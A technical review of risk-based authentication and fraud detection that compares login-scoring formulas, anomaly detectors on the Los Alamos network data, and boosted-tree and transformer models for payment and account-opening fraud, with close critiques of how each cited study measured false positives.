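- The very targeted attacker has gathered everything he can about one victim and may even have access to her device or network. Here the researchers used the 87 real takeovers.

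The simulated targeted attacker at Telenor is weaker than the one described, because he imitates a typical customer rather than a particular victim. At LinkedIn, the simulated phisher had the victim's user agent, and without reputation data the score detected only 19 percent of such attacks. The high detection rates for targeted attackers at Telenor therefore do not show that scoring protects against someone who has copied a victim's browser exactly.

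To measure the burden on legitimate users, the researchers set the score threshold to catch a chosen share of attackers. They then replayed every legitimate login in order, scored it against the user's history as it stood at that moment, and recorded whether the score would have triggered an extra check. The work took about a week and a half on a cluster with more than 2,400 processor cores. To save time, they scored simulated attacks on only the 10 percent of users with the most failed logins.

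A replay gives the number of checks but not the number of customers who would have failed them. It also adds every legitimate login to the history, including logins by people who might have been locked out.

### How often customers would have faced a check

The median customer with four logins in their history, about the average for this service, faced a check at every second login when the threshold was set to catch 99 to 99.5 percent of VPN or targeted attackers, and at every fourth login when it was set to catch 90 to 98 percent. For naive attackers, the service could catch 95 to 99 percent with a check at every fourth login. At slightly lower catch rates, the median customer faced no checks.

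Customers with more history did better. The next table gives the number of logins per extra check for the median customer with 12 logins.

| Share of attackers caught | Naive attacker | VPN attacker | Targeted attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 99.5% | 4 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 99% | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 98% | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 90% | no checks | 12 | 12 |

Wiefling and colleagues conclude that the system "rarely" requires more proof. That is a fair description compared with requiring a second factor at every login, but one check every four logins is a false positive rate of 25 percent for the median customer. Half of Telenor's customers logged in at most twice during the year, far fewer than the 12 logins in the table.

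Catching more of the 87 real takeovers soon requires many more checks on legitimate customers. A threshold that catches 68 of them (78 percent) means two checks for the median customer with 12 logins. Catching 72 (83 percent) would require seven checks, and catching 78 (90 percent) would require checking her at every login. A few of the thieves looked so much like the account's owner that no threshold on this score could catch them without an intolerable number of checks on her. The figures cover only takeovers that Telenor discovered, and those it missed may have been harder to distinguish from the owner's logins.

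Most attackers are less careful. Of the attacks the researchers identified, 97 percent came from outside the victim's country. A service that wanted to stop only these attacks could set a lenient threshold and leave most customers alone.

The formula did better than counting matches, mainly because it gives the service more thresholds to choose from. With match counting, the smallest possible change in the threshold cut the share of targeted attackers caught from 95.5 to 53 percent.

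### The heavier burden on infrequent users

The researchers sorted users into five groups by how long they usually went between logins, from about a day to more than 30 days. They left out people with too few logins to classify, so the comparison excludes the newest and least active customers.

When the threshold caught 99 percent of VPN and targeted attackers, the average daily user was checked at every fourth login. People who logged in weekly or less often were checked almost every time. The less-than-monthly group had significantly more checks than the daily, weekly and several-weeks groups, but the gap between daily and weekly users was not significant in the statistical test at a stricter threshold.

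Wiefling and colleagues attribute this to changes that build up between logins, such as browser updates and new IP addresses. The formula's final factor has the same effect, because it gives a higher score to anyone with a small share of all logins. The study does not separate the two causes. The distinction matters for a service that wants to treat infrequent users better, because it can change the final factor with one line of code but cannot stop browsers from updating.

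The study estimates that giving users who log in less than once a month roughly the same experience as daily users would lower the share of targeted attackers the service catches from 99.5 to 97 percent. The service would then miss six times as many of these attackers.

The researchers argue that the burden is limited, because someone who logs in monthly would face only about one check a month even if every login required one, and they expect people to accept that. They also warn that someone may be unable to complete an unexpected check after several months. An infrequent user may not discover that the service still has her old phone number until she needs to get in, whereas a daily user would notice quickly.

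### Changing the threshold, the history and the attack data

Legitimate users' scores fell as their histories grew, so a single threshold is too strict for new users or too lenient for established ones. Wiefling and colleagues tried a threshold that falls as the number of stored logins rises. They trained regression models on 100,000 consecutive legitimate logins, after removing the highest 5 percent of scores, to estimate the usual score at each history length. With this threshold, the median customer faced checks at no more than half of her logins, even when it caught more than 99.5 percent of the simulated attackers.

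The result depended on which 100,000 logins the model was trained on. Across 24 samples from different parts of the year, the simplest version caught between 86 and 99 percent of targeted attackers and between 68 and 85 percent of the real takeovers. The researchers recommend it only as a starting point that administrators should adjust.

They also tested how much login history the service needs. When it was set to catch at least 99 percent of targeted attackers but kept less than six months of logins, even daily users faced a check almost every time. Three months was enough against naive attackers. Deleting old records therefore helps protect customers' privacy but gives up some protection against targeted attackers.

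Surprisingly, adding attack data made the score worse in most tests. The researchers first used each user's number of failed logins to estimate how likely attackers were to target that user. Catching most of the very targeted attacks then took fewer checks, probably because thieves had already tried those accounts, but catching the other three types of attacker took more. When the researchers also used how often each address and browser appeared among failed logins, more checks were needed for all four types. Attackers choose popular browsers, so honest people who used those browsers got high scores too.

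Reputation data improved detection of compromised accounts at LinkedIn, so the two studies seem to disagree, possibly because they used different data. LinkedIn had an internal system that rated addresses and browsers for abuse, whereas the Telenor researchers counted failed logins, many of which come from users who forgot their passwords.

The results for round-trip time were more encouraging in the Telenor data than in the student data, where it caused many false positives. Telenor had measured it for some customers' phones, and the researchers used it in place of the full IP address while keeping the provider and country. On the 2.5 million logins with both a round-trip time and an IP address, the two versions performed almost equally well. At the strictest setting, using round-trip time led to slightly more checks, but a service that used it would no longer have to store the address.

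All of these results come from one service in one country. The researchers note that phone shop staff often set up accounts for people in rural Myanmar, so many accounts there share a connection for innocent reasons. A threshold that works well in Norway could work poorly in Myanmar.

### Why the Telenor researchers rejected general anomaly detectors

Freeman's formula is close to simple counting. The researchers also tried several more modern methods on part of the data, including isolation forests, which flag events that random splits quickly separate from the rest, and one-class support vector machines, which draw a boundary around normal examples. They gave four reasons for rejecting these methods.

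The login data consists of categories with no natural order, such as Firefox and Chrome, whereas isolation forests and similar methods work best with numbers, such as times or sensor readings. A common workaround gives each category its own yes-or-no column, but it puts every browser that is new to the model in the same "unknown" column. In the researchers' tests, these unknown values lay too close to the familiar ones, and the classifications were inaccurate.

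The average user also had only about four records per feature. A model trained on so few examples rated almost every login as risky unless all its values matched earlier ones. Training on all users together was no better, because their addresses and browsers varied so much that hardly anything looked unusual.

Their third objection was that these methods do not compare a user's history with everyone else's. After a browser update, Freeman's formula at least takes into account that the new version has become common, whereas in a model of one user's past the new version is only a value that has not appeared before.

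Finally, the detectors need retraining as users' habits change, and the researchers found them slow. They report 2.5 seconds for an isolation forest and 270 milliseconds for a one-class support vector machine, against 0.003 milliseconds for Freeman's score. This comparison may be unfair, because they also give 0.003 milliseconds as the time to look up a single count in memory. A complete score against all 12.5 million logins took about 200 milliseconds, only slightly less than the support vector machine, even after they had made it 28 times faster.

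The argument about sparse data is the most convincing of the four, but its strength depends on how often people log in to the service. An employer whose staff log in several times a day has far more records per person. The researchers also published no error rates for the methods they rejected, so readers can't tell how much worse those methods performed.

### Learned scorers since the Telenor study

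Telenor's original data no longer exists, because the researchers had to delete it to protect customers' privacy. They published a synthesized data set in its place. To make it, they replaced every value with a random pseudonym, shuffled the order somewhat, and assigned new locations, addresses and browsers while keeping the statistical relations between them. They drew the response times at random to fit the new locations and added noise to the login times. They then repeated their own analyses on the synthesized data and confirmed that it behaved like the original. It is therefore a good test for scores that count how often values occur, but a weaker one for models that rely on the exact timing of a person's logins.

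*F-RBA* (Fereidouni, Hafid and colleagues, 2024) used this data set to test a federated system, in which each customer's device trains a model on that customer's logins and sends only the model's parameters to a central server. The server averages the parameters and returns a shared model. The model is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal records, and the system treats a login as unusual if the model reconstructs it badly. To make customers comparable, the system converts each feature of a login into a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely it resembles the user's past logins.

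The system caught about 88 percent of anomalous logins and did better overall than an isolation forest, a one-class support vector machine and a clustering method. The data is Telenor's synthesized set, although Fereidouni and colleagues describe it as real-world. They selected 500 users with between 200 and 6,417 records each, whereas the median Telenor customer logged in twice. They present the shared model as a solution to the cold start, but a test on such heavy users can't show that it is one. They also did not compare the system with Freeman's formula. The results therefore show that an autoencoder can beat other general anomaly detectors for users with long login histories.

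The design also has a security problem, because the device that is logging in calculates its own risk level and reports it to the server. A thief with a stolen password logs in from his own device. Fereidouni and colleagues assume that the application on the device is secure and reliable, but a thief who can alter it could report a low risk.

Other researchers have trained models on labelled attacks, especially with gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees so that each corrects the errors of those before it. XGBoost and LightGBM are two popular libraries for this. XGBoost was the best single model in the dissertation *Bridging the Gap Between Security and Convenience*, which compared several kinds of model trained on more than 17 million events from a large single sign-on platform. A LightGBM scorer also had a lower equal error rate than Freeman's formula in a direct comparison.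 This is evidence that boosted trees can use combinations of features that the formula treats as independent. But the equal error rate describes only one threshold, and a service that wants to catch 99 percent of attackers needs to know how many customers it would interrupt at the threshold that achieves this.

Such models need examples of takeovers, which are scarce. Telenor confirmed 87 takeovers in a year, among 12.5 million successful logins. Researchers can add artificial attacks or give the real ones more weight, but the results then depend on how closely the training and test data resemble real takeovers.

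*A hybrid machine learning and explainable AI framework for optimizing risk-based authentication* (Sasikumar and Nagarajan, 2026) combines gradient boosting, XGBoost and a support vector machine. The system groups the resulting probabilities into low, medium and high risk, then adjusts the boundaries between the groups. Sasikumar and Nagarajan report 97.77 percent accuracy, 99.41 percent precision and 98.04 percent recall, which would be excellent for a bank or an online shop.

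If the three figures describe the same test, about 88 percent of the events must have belonged to the class that the model was trying to detect. If that class was takeovers, attacks outnumbered legitimate logins by about seven to one. If it was legitimate logins, the precision is the share of accepted logins that were genuine, and it does not indicate how many alerts were false. Either way, the reported precision does not predict the precision of alerts at a service like Telenor's.

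Sasikumar and Nagarajan also tested the system on collections of 2 million to 30 million records. On the smallest, allowed logins rose from 349,432 to 349,923 and denied logins fell from 1,462 to 1,228, which they count as an improvement. It is an improvement only if enough of the 491 additional logins came from the accounts' owners.

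## Finding unusual logins in workplace records without labelled attacks

Employers record far more logins per person than Telenor did, but they seldom have examples of attacks to learn from. Intrusions are rare and some go unnoticed. Even when an investigator finds one, it can be hard to tell the intruder's logins from the account owner's.

Employers cannot easily use each other's examples. In *Unified Host and Network Data Set*, Turcotte, Kent and Hash (2017) call the shortage of data from working company networks a critical deficiency in security research. They blame it mainly on the difficulty of protecting security and privacy while keeping the records detailed enough to be useful.

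### The Los Alamos data

Many researchers therefore test their detectors on records from the same network. In 2015, Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, released 58 days of records from its internal network. According to the laboratory's *Comprehensive, Multi-Source Cyber-Security Events*, they contain 1.65 billion events from 12,425 users and 17,684 computers, with codes such as U748 and C728 in place of most names. A login record gives the time, the accounts, the source and destination computers, the type of login and whether it succeeded. It does not give a browser or a location, so most of the signals used at consumer logins are missing.

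During those 58 days, a red team (people who attack a network with its owner's permission) broke into accounts, and a separate file lists some of the logins from the attack. Larroche (2026), in *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors*, notes that all the listed logins belong to one simulated intrusion and that almost all of them came from one computer, C17693. A detector that does well on this data has therefore caught the same intruder repeatedly, which is weaker evidence that it works than catching many different intruders would be.

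### How an isolation forest works

Most anomaly detectors first build a profile of normal records and then look for records that don't fit it. Liu, Ting and Zhou (2008), in *Isolation Forest*, proposed separating the odd records directly. Suppose each record describes one employee's day. The method builds a tree as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of records.
2. Pick a feature at random, such as the number of computers the employee logged in to, and a random value between the lowest and highest in the sample. Records below that value go to the left and the others go to the right.
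3. Do the same within each group until every record is alone or identical to the others in its group, or until the tree reaches a maximum depth.

An odd record usually ends up alone after a few splits, whereas a typical one has many similar records around it and takes longer to separate. The number of splits on the way to a record is its path length, h. One tree depends heavily on luck, so the method averages the path length over many trees. *A Meta-level Analysis of Online Anomaly Detectors* (2022) gives 100 as the number at which the scores usually vary least. The anomaly score is

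s = 2^(−E[h]/c(n)), where c(n) = 2 · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)) − 2(n − 1)/n

Here E[h] is the average path length and n is the number of records in each sample. The term c(n) is the expected path length for n records, so a record whose average path length equals c(n) scores 0.5. Scores near 1 indicate anomalies, and scores well below 0.5 indicate ordinary records.

For example, suppose five employees logged in to 2, 3, 4, 5 and 30 computers, and this is the only feature. The first split falls between 5 and 30 in 25 cases out of 28, and this isolates the employee who used 30. Over many trees, her path length averages 1.11. The employee who used 4 has neighbours on both sides, and his path length averages 3.46. For five records, c(5) is 2.57, so she scores 2^(−1.11/2.57) = 0.74 and he scores 2^(−3.46/2.57) = 0.39.

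The method picks every feature equally often, including features that attacks do not affect, so adding more of them can make the scores worse.

### What autoencoders, sequence models and login graphs can see

An isolation forest splits on one feature at a time, whereas an autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs records, can learn which values go together. If employees with many logins normally reach many computers, the autoencoder will poorly reconstruct a day with hundreds of logins to a single computer, even though neither number is unusual by itself.

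Both methods usually work on hourly or daily totals, which lose the order of events. A sequence model learns which events tend to follow others. The version tested in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) uses the last two events to predict the next one, and raises an alert if the actual event is not among the ten most likely. It could flag an employee who opens the right applications in a strange order, but it cannot detect impossible travel because it ignores the time between events. On simulated company records with 70 malicious insiders, it caught all 70 but raised about 12,400 false alerts a day.

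A login graph represents each computer as a point and each login from one computer to another as a line between them. It is suited to detecting lateral movement, in which an intruder uses one compromised computer to get into the next. Each login may use a valid password at a normal hour, but an unusual connection can reveal the intruder, such as one from a computer in human resources to a server that nobody in that department uses. Graph methods learn which connections are likely and flag the unlikely ones. Some combine all the training data into a single graph, which loses the timing. Others build a graph for each period or keep the exact time of every login, but Larroche notes that this extra detail can require more computation and produce more false positives.

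### The Wells Fargo test

In November 2026, Ghantasala and colleagues published a test of a reduced version of their Wells Fargo design on the Los Alamos data. They used the first 30 days, which contain all the red team's activity, and kept only logins by user accounts. They included all 98 accounts the red team had used and about a tenth of the others, which left 16.1 million events from 1,231 users.

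They scored user-days, meaning everything one account did in one day, and counted a user-day as an attack if the red-team file listed that account on that day. The detector received four groups of features:

- Counts for the day, such as logins, failures, computers reached and active hours.
- New or rare values, such as computers the user had not reached in the previous 14 days.
- The day's counts divided by the user's own average. For users with little history, this average was pulled towards that of their peer group.
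- Comparisons with the peer group on the same day.

The data does not include job titles, so an algorithm sorted users with similar activity into eight groups. The peer comparison subtracts the group's median from the user's value and divides the result by 1.4826 times the group's typical distance from the median. If the median is five computers and the typical distance is two, an employee who reaches 20 computers scores (20 − 5)/(1.4826 × 2) = 5.1.

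The researchers trained an isolation forest of 200 trees on the previous 14 days of data, excluding user-days it had already flagged, and retrained it every week. They scored 13,102 user-days over 16 days, including 60 attack user-days from 47 users. They set the threshold from recent scores so that about ten user-days would exceed it each day, the number of alerts they assumed a team could review.

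The table compares the full detector with two simple alternatives: a one-line rule that ranks user-days by how many computers the user reached for the first time, and an isolation forest that used only the day's counts. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack day scores higher than a randomly chosen normal day, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall, and a random ranking would get 0.5 percent. The last two columns count what each method found among the ten user-days it scored highest each day.

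| Method | AUC | Average precision | Attack days found (of 60) | Attacked users found (of 47) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line rule | 0.761 | 1.5% | 3 | 3 |
| Isolation forest, counts only | 0.764 | 2.4% | 11 | 5 |
| Full detector | 0.734 | 2.2% | 7 | 2 |
| Full detector without peer comparisons | 0.769 | 2.1% | 5 | 2 |
| Full detector without new and rare values | 0.729 | 2.8% | 11 | 4 |
| Full detector, 7-day baseline | 0.775 | 2.1% | 5 | 2 |
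| Full detector, 21-day baseline | 0.696 | 2.3% | 9 | 3 |

The full detector had a lower AUC than both simple methods. With the threshold set for ten alerts a day, it averaged 9.5, with a precision of 4.6 percent and a recall of 11.7 percent. Over the 16 days, it raised about 152 alerts, seven of them correct, and missed 53 attack days. Ghantasala and colleagues call the result negative.

The paper also states that the full detector found fewer attack days than both simple methods in its top ten alerts per day, but its own figures show that the detector found seven and the one-line rule found three. With only 60 attack days, chance could easily explain a gap of 0.03 in AUC or of four attack days. The test therefore does not prove that the full detector is worse than the simple methods, but it does show that baselines, rare values and peer groups together brought no visible benefit over counting.

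The researchers offer two explanations: the peer groups were clusters of similar users rather than real departments, and a few red-team logins are easy to miss among a full day of ordinary work. The data also lacked the browser, application and business information that the design relies on, and the researchers did not tune the detector on the test period. An improved version might perform better, but they have not tested one.

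Precision would be lower in practice than in the sample because the full network would have about nine times as many normal user-days. If the detector flagged them at the same rate, its seven correct alerts would come with more than 1,300 false ones, and precision would be about 0.5 percent.

Canale's test on the whole network supports this concern. His isolation forest scored hourly activity and found 34 percent of 169 red-team cases, but it produced 3,700 false positives a day. When limited to 100 a day, it found none. Baselines of each user's behaviour found 37 percent with 32,000 false positives a day, and the sequence model found 18 percent with 30,000. Only a system that combined several signals, including one from a login graph, found any cases when limited to ten false positives a day. It raised one correct alert, which covered 19 of the 169 cases.

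The low recall is less discouraging than the low precision. As Larroche argues, an intruder usually makes several moves, and an analyst who recognises one can find the others. Seven correct alerts could have been enough to expose the whole red-team operation, provided the analysts were not already used to dismissing alerts.

### Why unusual is not the same as malicious

At the end of a quarter, a finance team works late and opens applications it rarely uses otherwise. A 14-day baseline doesn't include the previous quarter-end, so every accountant looks unusual compared with her own history. Comparing her with her peers helps if the peer group is well chosen. When the group's median rises from 5 computers to 18 during the rush, an employee who reaches 20 scores 0.7 instead of 5.1. The Wells Fargo design also lets the organisation mark such periods as expected, but the same allowance then applies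 to a thief using an accountant's login that week.

A broken automated service is a harder case. If someone changes a password but forgets to update the program that backs up files every night, the program keeps submitting the old password at regular intervals and fills the log with failures. Ghantasala and colleagues simulated this by adding 50 to 150 regularly spaced failed logins to normal user-days. They also simulated several attacks, and measured how well the full detector's score separated each type of activity from normal days.

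| Simulated activity | AUC |
|---|---|
| Broken automated service | 0.990 |
| Guessing passwords for one account | 0.969 |
| Exploring many unfamiliar computers | 0.966 |
| A few successful logins from one or two new computers | 0.700 |
| A few logins to new computers at night | 0.641 |

The detector was best at finding broken services, the one simulated activity that was not an attack. It was much worse at finding someone who already has the right password and uses it sparingly, as often happens in account takeover. In a run with the usual alert threshold, it flagged 52.5 percent of the broken services and about 1 percent of the two quiet attacks. It could not have flagged every simulated event, because they outnumbered the available alerts by more than two to one, but it prioritised the wrong ones.

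An alert about a broken service is still useful if it reaches the people who can repair it. One purpose of the expert-written rules in the Wells Fargo design is to send it to them. If alerts were ranked by anomaly score alone, the security team would see the one about the broken service before the one about the thief.

Legitimate work can resemble an attack even more closely. System administrators connect to many computers and use powerful accounts, as intruders do. *ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) reports that detectors using computer audit logs have trouble telling administrators' work from attacks. Canale found that the red team's logins in the Los Alamos data looked like the millions of other logins in which a user accessed a computer for the first time.

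### A newer method with much better results

*CyberGFM*, by King, Trindade and colleagues (2026), reports an AUC of 0.9994 and an average precision of 76 percent on the Los Alamos data. The method treats paths through a login graph as sentences. It starts at one computer and follows random connections to others, listing the computers along the way. A small language model learns to fill in computers hidden from these lists, just as such models learn to fill in missing words. A new connection gets a high anomaly score if the model rates its destination as unlikely, given the path that led to the source computer and details such as the amount of data sent.

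King and colleagues also ran four older graph methods on the same training and test data. The best of them, Argus, had an average precision of 23 percent. The comparison is good evidence that CyberGFM beats the older methods under these conditions. But the figures can't be compared with those from the Wells Fargo test, because King and colleagues scored connections between computers rather than user-days and made the task easier in several ways.

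The study used only the first 14 days of data and only logins made with NTLM, one of several Windows login protocols. The red team used NTLM, but a company would not know in advance which protocol an attacker would use. The study also merged repeated logins, which left about 3 million connections, 439 of them malicious.

The test then included all 439 malicious connections but only 10 percent of the normal ones, or about one attack for every 700 normal connections. This sampling raises precision. Suppose that 76 of every 100 alerts were real at some threshold. If the test had included all the normal connections and the model had flagged them at the same rate, the 24 false alerts would have become 240, and precision would have dropped from 76 to 24 percent.

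They also did not split the data by time, so the model could learn from normal connections made after the attack it was supposed to detect, whereas a company's detector can learn only from past records. King and colleagues explain that many computers first appear in the records during or after the attack, and that their model cannot score a computer it has not seen in training.

Larroche's re-evaluation shows how much such choices can matter. Larroche, who works for the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, tested Argus and two other graph methods on the same network under stricter conditions. He trained the detectors on the first 41 hours, before the attack began, and tested them on all remote logins after that. Of these 369.6 million events, 702 were malicious, or about one in 526,000.

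Argus's average precision was originally reported as 32.27 percent but was only 0.09 percent in Larroche's test, although its AUC fell only from 0.998 to 0.984. A detector can rank an attack above 98 percent of normal logins and still be useless to an analyst, because 2 percent of 369.6 million logins is more than 7 million. Larroche has an interest in the outcome because he published a competing detector in *Designing a Reliable Lateral Movement Detector Using a Graph Foundation Model* (2025). But his main changes, such as testing on later data and keeping all the normal logins, match the conditions an employer would face.

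He did not test CyberGFM, so its average precision under these conditions is unknown. It might well still be higher than that of Argus. But CyberGFM could not score any login involving a computer that first appeared after the 41 hours of training, and employers add new computers all the time.

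## Models trained on past fraud for payments and new accounts

Unlike most employers, banks and card companies have a steady supply of confirmed fraud cases. Cardholders dispute payments they did not make, and banks sometimes find that the holder of an unpaid account does not exist. A model can learn from these cases, although some fraud is confirmed late or not at all.

### From an event to a row of features

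Such a model learns from a table in which each row is one payment or application. The last column holds the label, 1 for fraud and 0 for legitimate, and the other columns hold features. The raw record of a card payment has only 10 to 20 basic fields, such as the amount, the time and the merchant, according to *TransactionGPT* (2025), a paper from Visa's research arm. Engineers calculate hundreds or thousands more columns, mostly from earlier events.

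Many of the input columns are counts and sums over recent hours and days, such as the number of payments in the last hour or the money sent this week. *Temporal Contrastive Transformer for Financial Crime Detection* (2026), a study of business payments, uses only simple ones that a bank can compute in real time, including the number of transactions and the time since the last one. Other columns describe links, such as how many accounts have used the same phone. Every count has to stop at the moment of the payment, because the model won't have later data when it is in use.

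*Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) describes three sources of features for new-account applications: answers on the form, such as employment status; checks on those answers, such as whether the phone number is valid; and counts across applicants, such as the number of applications from one postcode. Answers on the form can be wrong because a fraudster lied or an honest applicant mistyped.

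### How boosted trees turn rows into a probability

*TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) names gradient-boosted trees as a typical model for such tables. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about a row until it reaches an end point, called a leaf, which holds a number. Boosting adds up the numbers from many small trees. Cruz, Belém and colleagues (2022), in *FairGBM*, set out the procedure, which in its ordinary form works as follows:

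1. Give every row the same starting value, the log-odds of fraud, ln(p/(1 − p)). If 1 percent of rows are fraudulent, this is −4.60.
2. Calculate each row's error, which is its label minus its predicted probability. At first this is 0.99 for a fraudulent row and −0.01 for a legitimate one.
3. Build a small tree that groups rows with similar errors.
4. Add a fraction of the tree's output to each row's log-odds and return to step 2.

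After the last tree, the model converts the total log-odds f into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−f)), which always lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose that 200 rows, each with a predicted fraud probability p of 1 percent, land in one leaf of the first tree, and 20 of them are fraudulent. Leaving aside optional penalties on large values, XGBoost and LightGBM calculate the leaf's value by dividing the sum of the errors by the sum of p(1 − p), which gives (20 − 2)/(200 × 0.0099) = 9.09. If the model adds only a tenth of this, to limit the influence of any one tree, the rows' log-odds rise from −4.60 to −3.69 and their predicted probability rises to 2.4 percent. The true share of fraud in the leaf is 10 percent, so later trees still have errors to correct.

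### One payment by hand

In this invented example, a customer usually sends about €60 at a time. Today someone sends €900 from her account to a new recipient, the third payment within an hour. The example uses a model with four trees, though a real one might have hundreds. The table shows the model's scores for the same payment made from three phones.

| | Phone new to her account, used on three other accounts this week | Phone she bought today | Her usual phone |
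|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −4.6 | −4.6 | −4.6 |
| Tree 1: large amount, new recipient | +1.8 | +1.8 | +1.8 |
| Tree 2: new phone? Used on other accounts? | +2.1 | +0.7 | −0.5 |
| Tree 3: three payments within an hour | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Tree 4: account open for over five years | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Total log-odds | −0.5 | −1.9 | −3.1 |
| Probability of fraud | 38% | 13% | 4% |

The second tree tests two conditions, so a new phone adds more to the score when strangers' accounts have also used it. Freeman's formula for logins cannot make this distinction. The middle column shows an honest customer whose payment is rated three times as risky because she bought a phone.

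### Rare fraud, resampling and distorted probabilities

When 99 percent of rows are legitimate, a model that never flags anything is 99 percent accurate, as Cruz and colleagues point out. Fraudulent rows also have little influence on training because there are few of them. Engineers can compensate by deleting legitimate rows at random (undersampling), repeating fraudulent rows (oversampling), or giving each fraudulent row more weight in the error.

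In *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021), Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues undersampled legitimate bank applications until fraud made up 5, 10 or 20 percent of the training data. Their data had about 99 legitimate applications for each fraudulent one, so to reach 10 percent they kept only nine of every 99, or one in 11. Giving each fraudulent row a weight of 11 would have achieved the same balance without discarding data, but training would have taken longer.

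Either method makes the model overestimate fraud. Among applications with any given combination of features, the number of legitimate ones falls to about an eleventh, while the number of fraudulent ones stays the same. The odds of fraud in the training data are therefore 11 times the real odds. If β is the share of legitimate rows kept and q is the model's output, the real probability is

p = βq/(βq + 1 − q)

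With β = 1/11, an output of 50 percent means a real probability of 1/12, or 8.3 percent. The expected loss on a €900 payment is therefore €75, whereas the uncorrected output would give €450. A bank that compares expected costs would block far too many payments if it used the uncorrected figure. The correction does not change the order of the scores, so a bank that only flags the highest-scoring 1 percent does not need it.

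The formula corrects only for the resampling. The model may still be overconfident for other reasons, so a bank should also test it on events with the normal share of fraud. Roughly one in ten of the payments that the model rates at about 10 percent should be fraudulent. If not, the bank can fit a curve that converts scores into observed fraud rates.

A well-calibrated model can become miscalibrated when the fraud rate changes. In the data that Jesus and colleagues describe, the monthly share of applications that were fraudulent varied between 0.85 and 1.5 percent. If the rate rose from 0.85 to 1.5 percent and nothing else changed, applications that the model rated at 10 percent would have a 16 percent chance of being fraudulent.

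### The account-opening data and the 5 percent limit

The applications in these studies come from a bank in the European Union that offers accounts online, each with a credit line. Researchers at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection, studied more than 500,000 applications, of which about 1 percent were fraudulent. The 2021 paper reports six months of data, and the two 2022 papers report eight. The fraudsters used stolen or synthetic identities and typically tried to spend the whole credit line before the bank noticed.

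The researchers seek the model that catches the most fraud while flagging at most 5 percent of legitimate applicants. They set the threshold on data kept apart from training, at the score that 5 percent of legitimate applicants exceed, and count the fraudulent applications that score higher. Banks typically impose such a limit because wrongly flagged customers may go elsewhere, according to Jesus and colleagues. The limit is a business compromise, and Cruz and colleagues also mention 3 percent. In this setting, flagged applicants are rejected without an extra check that would let honest ones prove their identity, even though the European Union treats a bank account as a basic right.

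The 2021 study trained over 10,000 models of five types. The models selected purely for detection caught about 68 percent of fraud on new data, and LightGBM generally did best. With these models, a bank that received 100,000 applications, 1,000 of them fraudulent, would stop 680 fraudsters and turn away 4,950 of the 99,000 legitimate applicants, about seven for each fraudster stopped. Much of the later work on this data examines how rejections of legitimate applicants differ between age groups.

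Jesus and colleagues report higher detection rates at the same limit: 75.4 percent for LightGBM, 69.1 percent for a random forest (many decision trees trained separately), 62.9 percent for logistic regression and 60.6 percent for a single decision tree. The higher LightGBM figure may reflect a different period or split of the data. LightGBM's lead of more than 12 percentage points over logistic regression suggests that much of the evidence of fraud is in combinations of features.

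The original applications are private, so the researchers published an artificial version, the Bank Account Fraud data. It consists of six sets of one million applications, with 30 features per application. Five of the sets contain deliberate distortions for testing fairness. The researchers added noise to the real records and trained 70 generators, neural networks that learn to produce records a second network cannot distinguish from the training data. They chose the generator whose data gave the best fraud detection.

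The artificial data still differs considerably from the original. The table shows the share of fraud caught at the 5 percent limit for each combination of training and test data.

| Training data | Test data | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 75.4% |
| Artificial | Real | 62.7% |
| Artificial | Artificial | 56.0% |
| Real | Artificial | 37.2% |

The two features most strongly correlated with fraud in the real data were only about half as strongly correlated with it in the public, artificial version. A method's detection rate on the public data is therefore a poor guide to how well it would work at a bank. The data is more useful for comparing methods under identical conditions, and its creators warn against using models trained on it to detect real fraud.

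### Large models pretrained on transactions

Hand-built features compress a customer's history into a few hundred numbers. Since late 2025, several payment companies have published models that also take the sequence of events as input. They use transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, which can relate each event to the others. The companies pretrain these models on a task that needs no fraud labels, so they can use billions of unlabelled payments. They then train them further on the far smaller number of labelled payments.

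The pretraining tasks differ. *TransactionGPT* predicts the time, amount, merchant and merchant category of the next payment. *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes another Visa model, which predicts 16 attributes of the next payment and two payment-network signals about the current one. Both Visa models also learn from labels during the same training, so pretraining and fraud detection are not strictly separate.

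*PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) presents a model from the online bank Revolut that is trained to fill in hidden parts of a customer's record. The hidden part can be a single value, a whole event or every value of one field. The record includes payments, movements within the app and messages from the bank. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model from the payment company Ant International that is trained to match the first part of a payment history with a statistical summary of what happened next. This model also uses hand-built features and a graph of links between users.

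| Source and company | Training data | Gain over the company's existing model | Information on false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TransactionGPT*, Visa | 100 million sequences of eight payments | 22.5% on an undisclosed measure | None in the fraud results |
| Yeh and colleagues, Visa | About 6 billion payments by 30 million cardholders | 111% on an in-house measure | None |
| Ostroukhov and colleagues, Revolut | 24 billion events from 26 million users | Precision up 16.7%, recall up 64.7% | Only the relative change in precision |
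| Han and colleagues, Ant International | Internal payment data, total size undisclosed | 29.8% of fraud caught, up from 7.4% | Flags limited to 0.5% of payments |

None of these results includes a false positive rate. This matters because precision can improve while more honest customers are flagged, as Revolut's figures illustrate. Revolut withholds the absolute numbers as commercially sensitive, but suppose the old model caught 400 of 1,000 frauds with a precision of 20 percent, and so raised 1,600 false alarms. With the reported gains, the new model would catch 659 frauds with a precision of 23.3 percent and raise about 2,160 false alarms. At the thresholds behind Revolut's figures, the new model flags more legitimate events than the old one unless the old precision was above about 64 percent.

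It is also somewhat unclear from the two Visa papers how much the new training tasks contribute. Without hand-built features, *TransactionGPT* did 87 to 90 percent worse than the existing model. With those features, a transformer that used only the current payment beat the existing model by 7.7 percent, and an early version that also used the history did no better. The larger gain came only after a redesign of how the model combines the two.

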